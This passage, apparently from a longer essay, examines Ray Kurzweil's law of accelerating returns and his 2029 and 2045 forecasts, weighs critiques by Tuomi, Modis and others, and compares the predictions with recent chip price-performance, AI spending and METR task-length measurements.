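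Some people in the AI industry now talk as if they would have their minds uploaded. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026), a Guardian article, opens with a dinner party in Silicon Valley. The host told the guests, all of whom worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their consciousnesses instead. Spinney heard this from a European researcher, who was paraphrasing, and one host's remark is little evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. The host was offering uploading as a replacement for having children, which goes further than the surgery in *Mind Children*, a way for people to outlive their bodies.

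## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the merger of 2045

Ray Kurzweil relies on much the same hardware trend as Moravec. But while Moravec's imagined patient leaves the body behind, Kurzweil expects people to keep their bodies, at least at first, and take the machines into their brains. His companies made machines that read print aloud and software that takes dictation. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) explains that he began to model technology trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. Inventors have to forecast the parts and prices that will exist when a product is ready, and design for those.

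At the end of his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the late 1980s, Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence before 2050, and he found it hard to imagine what would come afterwards. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* he dated the singularity, which he sees as the culmination of people's merger with their technology, to about 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), and The New Republic's review, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, found him even more confident than before.

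### Better tools and new methods

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) sets out the theory behind his forecasts. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and he thinks both speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the time Kurzweil (2004) restated the theory more briefly in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, engineers were designing new computers on existing ones, which worked out many of the details. Kurzweil adds a second kind of feedback, in which people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful, so the growth rate itself rises.

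Each method follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Kurzweil claims that a new method then takes over, so the separate S-curves join into one long exponential. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes to get more computing for the money, until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios, and computer makers could switch to them.

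Kurzweil's forecast also depends on how soon new computing methods replace old ones. Suppose each method makes computing 1,000 times cheaper before it reaches its limits. If every method takes 20 years to do this, progress is exponential across the whole sequence. If the first takes 20 years, the second 40 and the third 80, new methods keep arriving, but growth gets slower and slower. Kurzweil's forecast requires each method to take less time than the last. He counts at least four transitions between methods in the history of computing, which is a small sample for predicting when the next will come.

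He also answers the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He replies that technology draws on the tools left by earlier stages and on a constant supply of new ideas and market conditions, and that neither runs out the way grass does. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit to computing but thinks the limit won't be important for a century or more. This reply leaves out money and electricity, which the computer industry also needs and which could run short much sooner.

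Kurzweil also applies the law to progress in general. He estimates that the rate at which new methods replace old ones doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The total is 20,460 years if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, with ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. This difference matters little, but a bigger problem is that nobody has a unit of progress, so the doubling depends on which inventions Kurzweil counts as new methods.

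### Forty-nine machines

For computing he has a much better measure. Kurzweil took 49 well-known calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century and plotted how many instructions per second each gave for $1,000, after allowing for inflation. They belong to five kinds of hardware:

- electromechanical calculators, like those that processed the 1890 US census
- relay machines, which British codebreakers used in the Second World War
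- vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS
- transistor computers, which engineers used in the first space launches
- integrated circuits, the chips in personal computers

Kurzweil plotted price-performance on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. He expected a straight line but found one that bent upwards. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He concluded that growth was double exponential, meaning the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

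Moore's law covers only the last of the five kinds of hardware. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when transistor parts would be only a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional chips to take over. One candidate was carbon nanotube circuits. He calculated that a cubic inch of them would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

Kurzweil can also use the chart to answer people who regard Moore's law as a target that the industry set itself. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, had called it "a set of industry expectations and goals". But price-performance was already growing exponentially half a century before the chip industry existed. This shows that growth can begin without a shared target, though chip makers may still have needed one to keep up the pace once progress became as expensive as it is now.

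### From two assumptions to a double exponential

Kurzweil's essay includes a small mathematical model of the two kinds of feedback. V stands for the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t for time. C₁ and C₂ are constants. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

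- V = C₁W
- dW/dt = C₂V

dW/dt is the rate at which W grows. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, which means the rate at which people learn is proportional to what they already know. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge and e is about 2.718. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so it grows exponentially too.

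This produces a straight line on the logarithmic chart. To get the upward bend, Kurzweil brings in N, the amount that people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially by itself:

- N = C₃e^(C₄t)
- dW/dt = C₂NV = C₁C₂C₃e^(C₄t) × W

Knowledge still grows in proportion to itself, but the proportion now rises exponentially along with spending. The solution is W = W₀ × exp[(C₁C₂C₃/C₄) × e^(C₄t)], where exp[x] means e^x and W₀ is now just a constant. The exponent itself contains an exponential, so this is a true double exponential.

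*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives the correct solution for the growth of computing power. His 2001 essay mistakenly calls V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t) a double exponential. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the formula is only Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). By the tenth step, an exponent that grows as t² reaches 100, while one that starts at 2 and doubles at each step reaches 1,024. The growth rate in the essay's formula therefore rises linearly instead of exponentially. The error did not affect Kurzweil's dates, because he took them from a separate formula he had fitted to the 49 machines.

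A more serious question is whether knowledge grows in exact proportion to computing power. Moravec had explored this in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, using the equation dx/dt = x^a. Growth is exponential only when a is exactly 1. When a is 2, x becomes infinite after a finite time, which surprised him. The same happens for any value above 1, though later if a is only slightly above 1. When a is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If a is ½, for example, x eventually grows only as fast as t².

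Kurzweil considers values above 1 in his appendix but rejects them, arguing that finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge. He doesn't consider values below 1. He thinks his assumption is already conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a circuit and a program that are each twice as fast as before together make a computer four times as fast. This is a reason to expect a value above 1. But if engineers find the easy improvements first, each new one takes more computing to discover than the last, which suggests a value below 1. The model doesn't determine which effect is stronger, so that has to be estimated from data.

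### From the fitted curve to the human brain

Kurzweil's fitted formula for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, 3.4 is raised to the power of zero, which gives 1, so the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11, or −5. A thousand dollars then bought one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the exponent of 10 is 6 × 3.4 − 11, or 9.4. The table gives the results and implied doubling times for four years.

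| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time | Kurzweil's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 years | |
| 2000 | 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion | 14 months | |
| 2023 | About 10¹⁶ | 11 months | One human brain |
| 2049 | About 10²⁶ | 8 months | All human brains together |

The comparisons depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which Kurzweil reached by counting connections between nerve cells:

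- 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each = 10¹⁴ connections.
- 10¹⁴ connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

To estimate the computing power of the whole human race, he multiplied his estimate for one brain by ten billion people. On these figures, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined by 2049. When he wrote the appendix, the world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times that amount, so he predicted that machine intelligence would be billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence before the middle of the century.

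Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 200 times Moravec's, and he has changed it several times. In 2005 he lowered it to 10¹⁶ for a program that does the same job as the brain, and allowed 10¹⁹ for one that simulates every connection in detail. According to the Spanish website ICNS's review of the 2024 book, the largest supercomputers, which perform about 10¹⁸ calculations a second, are some 10,000 times as fast as a brain. That implies an estimate of about 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's. By the fitted formula, raising the estimate from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ delays the date by only 15 years, from 2016 to 2031.

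His graph also switches in 2000 to counting the simple calculations that a neural network performs, which he thought would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. He estimated that this brings the date forward by about six years.

Kurzweil accepted that enough hardware would not by itself make a machine intelligent. He expected researchers to get the software mainly by studying the brain, first in thin slices of frozen tissue and later from the inside, and then copying how each region works. The engineer Lloyd Watts had already built a working model of several regions involved in hearing. Kurzweil thought that a machine with human abilities would quickly surpass them because machines can copy what they learn to each other, whereas people cannot copy their knowledge of French or *War and Peace* to someone else. His company spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, and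 any other computer could then load the results in seconds.

Kurzweil dates this to 2029, when he expects a machine to pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and can't tell which is which. He has kept that date since 1999, though he has changed both his estimate of the brain's computing power and his description of the trend. In the 2024 book, he describes price-performance since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale and says it doubles about every sixteen months. That is a single exponential, with a longer doubling time than the eleven months the formula gives for 2023. He moved neither 2029 nor 2045, so the dates can't depend very closely on the formula.

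Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor for changes that unenhanced people could not follow, which he dates to 2045, and he says that growth will remain finite. He also describes a "knee" where an exponential curve turns sharply upwards, but a pure exponential has no such point. If you plot ten years of something that doubles every year, the curve seems to take off in about year seven. If you plot twenty years, it seems to take off in about year seventeen. Dating the singularity therefore requires a judgement about how fast a change people can follow, which the curve can't supply.

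### Nanobots in the capillaries

Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines through nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. In 2001 he expected nanobots to be practical by about 2030, because computers were getting cheaper and machines smaller at a steady rate. People would swallow or inject billions of nanobots, which would travel through the capillaries to every part of the brain. They would first scan the brain from close up and send out the results by radio.

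After that, nanobots could supply virtual reality. Sitting next to the nerve fibres from the eyes, ears and skin, they would block the real signals and replace them with artificial ones. When you decided to move your arm, they would stop the real arm from moving and move a virtual one. Kurzweil's evidence that this could work came from the Max Planck Institute, where scientists had built transistors that could detect a nearby neuron firing, or make it fire, without touching it. The scientists had used these transistors to control the movements of a living leech. Kurzweil thought the technology lacked only the right size and price.

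The most important use would be to extend the mind. Nanobots communicating by radio could act as new connections between distant neurons and link the brain to outside computers. Kurzweil expected them to expand human memory a trillion-fold. Existing surgical implants can reach only one or a few places in the brain. He thought nanobots would also have the advantages that they would need no operation and that people could tell them to leave.

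In the 2024 book he puts more emphasis on the connection to outside computers. Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s people will link the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for abstract thought, to "virtual neurons" in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have extended their minds many millions of times over. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The merger is the fifth, after physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns ordinary matter into computers.

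Kurzweil's forecast has hardly changed since. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report from October 2026, repeats the dates of 2029 and 2045 and the journey through the capillaries. It adds that Kurzweil expects an intermediate stage by the end of this decade, in which computers will use the messages, photographs and videos people leave online to build digital copies of them, which he calls "You 2".

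### The shrinking biological share

Kurzweil says that AI will become an extension of people instead of competing with them. His own figures make this hard to believe, because in them the brain stays the same size while the machine part keeps growing.

Suppose that one day the machine part of a person's mind has as much computing power as the biological part, and that the machine part then doubles every year while the biological part stays the same. After n years, the biological share is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). It falls from a half to a third after one year, 3% after five, about 0.1% after ten and one part in a million after twenty. With a doubling time of sixteen months, the share still falls to 0.1%, but takes a little over thirteen years.

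There might be no period of equality. COSM, a technology conference, reported in 2019 that Kurzweil expected much of our thinking to be in the cloud in the 2030s, and non-biological thinking to become much better than biological thinking ten years after that. In the 2024 book, he says that the machine part will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time people connect to the cloud. A person would then go almost at once from entirely biological to less than 0.1% biological. People could still ask the nanobots to leave, as he promised in 2001, but they would be giving up nearly all of their mental capacity.

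Kurzweil could answer that the biological part of a merged mind might stay in control while doing little of the computing, just as a company's director does a tiny part of its work and still decides what the company does. But directors can understand what their staff tell them. According to Kurzweil, neurons work at a few hundred cycles a second and digital circuits at several billion, so the machine part could go through about ten million steps while a neuron fires once. The biological part might go on setting goals, but it would depend on the machine part to present the choices. Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading* that, in the long run, people who want to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems will probably have to do without their biological core entirely.

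It is unclear whether anyone would survive this merger. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil raises the same puzzles about copying and gradual replacement that apply to Moravec's view, and he doesn't claim to solve them. He would not accept a copy of his brain as himself, and he suspects that replacing the brain a little at a time amounts to making a copy and killing the original. But he also notes that the body replaces its own particles all the time.

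In a passage in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that even if microchips can support consciousness, the person who remains after too many changes may not be you. She warns that people who enhance themselves may unknowingly end their lives.

### Would it still be human?

Kurzweil has a different reply for humanity as a whole. In 2001 he wrote that non-biological intelligence should count as human because it derives entirely from a human-machine civilisation. In *The Singularity Is Near* he defined humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits, and said this quality will remain after the merger. He repeated both points in November 2026, telling *Fortune* that machine intelligence "did not come from Mars" and that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans".

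The first version counts too many machines as human. Moravec's robots also derive entirely from human civilisation, and he called them our successors. Machines that killed everyone would derive from it as well. If all of these count as human, nothing humanity builds can be its successor, and the distinction between merger and succession disappears.

The definition has a similar fault, since it includes an ambitious machine with no human past but excludes a person content with an ordinary brain. Kurzweil expects some people to remain content with ordinary brains. He says the new intelligences will seem to them like "transcendent servants", who look after these people's needs with a trivial part of their powers. These people would live much as Moravec's pensioners do, and for them the merger would be succession.

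A better reply would be that each person's memories and values survive the merger. This would separate merger from succession, since Moravec's robots were never people. The claim could also turn out to be false, so it can't be established by definition. Someone would have to show that a person's original values still guided the whole when the original brain was a thousandth of it.

### Repealing capitalism

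Kurzweil thinks economic competition will bring this about whether or not anyone plans it. At his speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the one before. The company could get perhaps a quarter of the price for the previous version, and it couldn't give away the version before that. Some competitors that fell behind went out of business. He expects millions of small improvements, each paying for itself, to lead to machines more intelligent than people. To stop this, he writes, we would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition".

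His experience shows that customers pay for better software, but governments don't have to allow everything customers would pay for. Capitalist countries ban some profitable drugs and make companies test others for years, and their regulators would presumably scrutinize a product that puts billions of robots in people's brains.

Kurzweil accepts some limits of this kind. In the same essay, he replies to Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called for giving up certain dangerous technologies, by supporting what he calls fine-grained relinquishment. For example, he wants engineers to agree not to build anything that can copy itself in the natural environment, and he wants regulators to help. So he thinks people can stop at least one line of development without repealing capitalism. His stronger point is that banning whole fields would drive them underground and leave them to the least responsible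 people. That might be true, but like Vinge's argument about rival countries, it is a claim about how well bans work and needs evidence.

The double exponential in Kurzweil's model depends on his assumption that N, the spending on computing, will keep growing exponentially. But investors and governments choose how much to spend. If they held spending constant, the equation would give an ordinary exponential, and if they stopped spending, dW/dt, the growth rate of knowledge about building computers, would be zero.

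Investors don't always follow the trend either. In January 2001 Kurzweil argued that the growth of the 1990s was not a bubble, and that share prices would triple if investors understood exponential growth. In 2005 he wrote that the rise in share prices between 1997 and 2000 had far exceeded what even exponential growth could justify. He maintained that internet use had grown smoothly through both the boom and the crash. If he is right, investment can fluctuate sharply even while a technology grows smoothly, which makes N the least predictable quantity in his model.

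### Evolution as the purpose of life

Near the end of the 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that evolution is the purpose of life and that it moves towards greater intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. People have described God as having all of these without limit, so in his view evolution comes ever closer to God but never arrives. He concludes that freeing the mind from its biological limits is a spiritual quest and that the singularity is the goal of our civilisation.

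Kurzweil's forecast does not depend on ideas such as destiny. He says that these ideas describe the result, and that his predictions come from the growth of technology and the economic pressure behind it. He is right about the logic, because someone who thinks life has no purpose can use the same equations and get the same dates.

Kurzweil also welcomes the merger, but the growth of computing gives no reason to want it. The reason he offers is that evolution is our purpose. (He also wants to cure diseases and extend life, but people could have those without becoming 99.9% machine.) The law of accelerating returns doesn't support the idea that evolution is our purpose. In his 2004 restatement, Kurzweil says that evolution increases order, which he defines as information that fits a purpose, and that in living things the purpose is survival. A tapeworm fits that purpose very well. Even if evolution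 also produces love, people still have to decide for themselves which of its products they want more of.

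## How the trend forecasts have fared

Kurzweil's formula gives the amount of computing that $1,000 should buy in any year, and Moravec gave a figure and a rough date. Both forecasts can now be compared with the price of real chips, although Kurzweil's view of the purpose of life can't be checked against later data. Their critics also made numerical forecasts, some of which have been less accurate than the ones they were criticizing.

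### Tuomi's missing transistors

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never been valid. One of his objections was that people kept changing it, which matters because evidence for one version isn't evidence for the others. In 1965 Moore counted components on the chips that cost least to make per component, but in 1975 he counted them on the most complex chips. Others later turned this into a law about processing power, then about the price of computing, and usually gave a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore says he never gave.

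Tuomi also doubted that Moore's first forecast had come true. In 1975 Moore supported it with a memory chip that was about to go on sale. The chip stored 16,384 bits, but Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components and treated it as having 64,000 in his calculations. He attributed a 640-fold increase since 1959 to larger chips and smaller components, and the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness".

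For microprocessors, Tuomi used Intel's figures, which run from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in the Pentium 4 of 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have given almost 1.5 billion. The doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 chip, and 54 months across the early Pentium families. The count then jumped, largely because Intel moved more memory onto the same piece of silicon as the processor. The date assigned to a chip also depends partly on the criterion used. The 16-kilobit memory chip could be dated to 1976, when it became available, or to about 1983, judging by the numbers shipped. At one doubling every two years, that gap amounts to an 11-fold difference.

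These are good objections to the 18-month version, but "never valid" is too strong. Growth from 2,250 transistors to 42 million in 29 years is 14.2 doublings, or one every 24.5 months, very close to the two years Moore gave in 1975.

Kurzweil replied in 2003 that his case rests on the price-performance of computing, and that transistor counts are only one part of it. This answers much of Tuomi's evidence, but not the problem of how to choose and date machines, which also affects Kurzweil's own set of 49 machines. Forecasting a date also requires the right doubling time, even if growth is exponential. Tuomi calculates that over four decades, doubling every year and doubling every three years give results that differ by a factor of about 100 million.

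### Exponentials and S-curves

Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, accepted that computing had grown exponentially and denied that it could go on. Modis is a physicist and forecasting consultant who had reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book for an academic journal. He argues that every exponential in nature is the beginning of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, assumes that growth is proportional both to the amount already there and to the room that remains:

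X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

X is the quantity at time t, M is its ceiling, α sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the midpoint, when X is half of M. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 added to it, so X is almost equal to M × e^(α(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential.

To see when the two curves separate, let p be the fraction of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached, so that X = M × p. Rearranging the equation gives e^(α(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p). The exponential therefore stands at M × p/(1 − p), which is 1/(1 − p) times as high as the S-curve. The excess, as a share of the S-curve's height, is 1/(1 − p) − 1, or p/(1 − p):

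- At 1% of the ceiling, the exponential is 1% too high.
- At 13%, it is 15% too high.
- At 50%, it is 100% too high.

Modis thinks nobody could confuse the two curves once they differ by 15%. At that point, the ceiling is about 7.7 times the current level.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is. Growth that has reached a thousandth of its ceiling looks the same as growth that has reached a hundredth. A 15% gap would be too small to see on a chart like Kurzweil's, which covers many powers of ten.

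Modis fills this gap by arguing that a process can't seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling. He compares earlier growth to a seedling that a rabbit can still eat. He infers that if computers already matter, they have at most about a 14-fold increase left. This is the weakest step in his case, because how much computers matter depends on what people do with them, which doesn't show how much better engineers could make them.

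Modis's own population figures show how unreliable a fitted ceiling can be. The S-curve he fits to the years from 1900 to 2009 levels off this century at no more than 10 billion people, while the one he fits to the last two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. He warns that the larger figure could be off by 75% either way, but the two ceilings differ more than a hundredfold.

Kurzweil claims that new methods keep taking over from old ones, but Modis argues that a chain of small S-curves forms a large one, which also levels off. In his model, the small curves last longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter as it nears its ceiling. Kurzweil takes the ever-faster replacement of methods as a sign of acceleration, but under this model it would be a sign that the technology is nearly exhausted.

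Modis tested this idea on Microsoft's operating systems. Windows XP had lasted longest before Microsoft replaced it, Vista lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 looked likely to last about half as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted. Microsoft later took more than six years, from 2015 to 2021, to replace Windows 10, longer than it had taken to replace XP.

### Milestones since the Big Bang

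Kurzweil's 2005 book also contains a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", on which the major events of cosmic and human history occur at ever shorter intervals. One version uses data that Modis had collected for his own articles. Modis took 302 milestones from about fifteen timelines and found that they clustered around 28 dates, starting with the Big Bang and ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

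To turn dates into a measure of change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 are equally important. A milestone followed by another after 50 years would therefore bring ten times as much change as one followed by another after 500.

Modis fitted two curves to the results. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, and the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor. The next milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018 and 2020. Even infinitely many gaps shrinking at this rate would add up to only about 12 years, and Modis calculated that by 2022 there would be a new milestone every six days. On the logistic curve, the next two milestones were due in 2033 and 2078.

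Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, returned to the question with twenty more years of data. He found no milestones at the dates that the exponential curve required and took this as evidence for the logistic. The exponential has certainly failed, since it required a milestone as important as the invention of agriculture every six days, and nothing close to that has happened. It is harder to say whether the logistic has succeeded, because someone could propose the smartphone as a milestone for 2008 or deep learning for 2015, and no measurement would show that they were wrong.

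The main objection to such charts is that people choose the milestones by hand. Modis admitted that he had supplied the dates for one of the timelines, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third came from a biology professor's assignment he found online. He also suspected that the acceleration might be an effect of memory, because people notice more events from recent times. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list, he wondered whether anyone would have heard of it in a thousand years.

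In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly points out that the chart measures time backwards from the present, so the line always leads to the day it is drawn. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's version to cover the last thirty years, which it had left out, the singularity appeared to be happening already. Someone using the same method in 1800 would have found it happening then.

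Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that the number of milestones per year fits the formula 2/(2029 − t) almost perfectly, where t is the year. The formula gives one milestone per thousand years in AD 29, one per century in 1829 and infinitely many in 2029. Korotayev doesn't expect the rate to become infinite, and thinks 2029 is more likely to mark the point at which change begins to slow. But selective memory could produce the same pattern if an event's chance of getting onto the list is inversely proportional to its age.

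None of this affects the chart of computing prices. It doesn't require anyone to judge which events were historically important, and the threshold it must reach, an estimate of the brain's computing power, doesn't depend on when the chart was made.

### What $1,000 buys

Any comparison has to specify the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. A chip can do far more 8-bit calculations per second than 32-bit ones, and AI programs often need only 8 or 16 bits. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. It counts bit-operations so that it can compare chips that work at different precisions, and estimates that $1,000 bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ of these per second by the end of 2025. Dividing that figure by the number of bits gives the approximate number of calculations per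 second. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 at the start of 2026.

| | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000, end of 2025 | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ | 8.8 × 10¹³ |
| Share of Moravec's target of 10¹⁴ | 175% | 88% |
| Shortfall against Kurzweil's formula | 630-fold | 1,260-fold |

Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁴ operations a second by about 2030. Chip makers reached that price-performance about four years early for 8-bit operations, and had almost reached it for 16-bit ones. This is a very good result for a forecast made in the 1990s, although the comparison is slightly generous to him. He had a complete general-purpose computer in mind, while these figures are for chips that specialise in neural-network arithmetic and cost far more than $1,000 each.

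Kurzweil's formula has done badly. It predicted that $1,000 would buy 1.75 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 2017, and actual performance at 8-bit precision is more than eight years behind. He used older dollars, and adjusting for inflation since 2000 would nearly double what $1,000 buys today, but a shortfall of more than 300-fold would remain. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his figure for one brain, in about 2036 instead of 2023.

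Kurzweil's older formula was wrong to predict double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself steadily increases. Price-performance has grown exponentially for a very long time, but without that steady increase. It doubled about 21 times in the 28 years between the 100-MIPS machine of 1998 and the 8-bit figure for the end of 2025, or once every 16 months, which matches the single exponential in Kurzweil's 2024 book. His older formula required the doubling time to have fallen to 11 months by 2023, but Epoch AI's figure of 49% growth a year means a doubling time of about 21 months.

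Hardware has also been a poor guide to when products arrive. Moravec thought that person-sized universal robots with 5,000 MIPS might be on sale by 2010. Ordinary desktop processors were well past 5,000 MIPS by then, but nobody was selling a robot that could do almost any simple chore. This fits John McCarthy's view that computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked ideas.

### Modis's ceilings

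Modis thought that the number of transistors on a processor would rise less than eightfold after 2012 and reach a ceiling by the late 2020s. His newest example, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, which puts his limit at about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion. That is 30 times as many as Poulson, or one doubling every 27 months. Tuomi would be right to object that the two counts are less comparable because much of the Apple chip is for graphics, but the rise would exceed eightfold even after allowing for this. Kurzweil was also wrong, since he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a new kind of hardware to replace flat silicon chips, which chip makers are still improving.

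Modis also forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would grow from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, then pause for about a decade. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024. Even if all of the roughly 800 million people in the United States and the EU were online, about 64% of people in the rest of the world would be too. Modis had expected a second wave of growth eventually, but it came without the pause.

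He also predicted that demand for computing would dry up, just as drivers have stopped asking for faster cars. So far, demand has grown.

The S-curve has had successes. Modis used data up to 1988 to forecast that AIDS deaths in the United States would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s, and they did so at about that share. Many people in 1988 had expected them to keep multiplying. Modis believes that society regulates dangerous trends without anyone intending it. His best-known example is that American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades after the mid-1920s, however many cars there were. He thinks Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s was unwittingly part of this regulation, and that someone else would have campaigned if Nader had not.

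The later figures count against Modis's theory. By the 2010s the death rate had fallen by about half. Modis attributes this to people switching to planes, but Americans were driving roughly twice as many miles as in 1980. Safer cars, seat-belt laws and better medical care are a more likely explanation, and people had to decide on each of them. The theory is as technocratic as anything in Kurzweil, because it also treats a curve as settling matters that people would otherwise have to argue about, and it would be a risky reason to leave AI alone.

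### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The total amount of computing has grown much faster than price-performance. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing every year, spending must be growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. More than half of the growth, measured in doublings, therefore comes from buyers spending more. If they held spending constant, the doubling time would lengthen from nine months to 21.

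The history of individual AI models is similar. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan cites Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in computing used to train leading models since 2018. Each year, developers used 1.7 times as many chips and ran them for 1.5 times as long, and the chips became 1.4 times as fast. By these figures, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the total growth.

This matters because spending cannot grow indefinitely. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months, it equaled 2.3% of US GDP. If it grew 1.7-fold every year from that level, it would exceed the whole of US GDP in seven or eight years. Four of the five companies already spend more on capital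 than their operations bring in, so they need outside money.

Modis's argument works much better for spending than for technology. If investors would never put more than 10% of GDP into such spending, they would already be 23% of the way to the ceiling, and by the formula above, an exponential would be 30% too high. Growth has not slowed in the latest figures, but anyone who extends the nine-month doubling to 2045 is forecasting the behavior of investors as well as engineers, which is also the problem with N in Kurzweil's equations.

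Calculations per second can also understate progress. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes another Epoch AI estimate, the number of AI agent requests that all the chips sold so far could handle at once. This number rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit performance rose 2.6-fold. Agents have to keep long texts in memory, and newer chips have more memory and faster links. When Epoch AI checked its estimate for one chip by running a model, it got about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the next generation of chips will be a smaller improvement than the last.

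### How long a task can AI complete?

Forecasters no longer have to infer what machines can do from the price of chips. METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, measures it directly with what it calls a time horizon:

1. Skilled people carry out a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer.
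4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A horizon of three hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person three hours, though the model itself may work much faster. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

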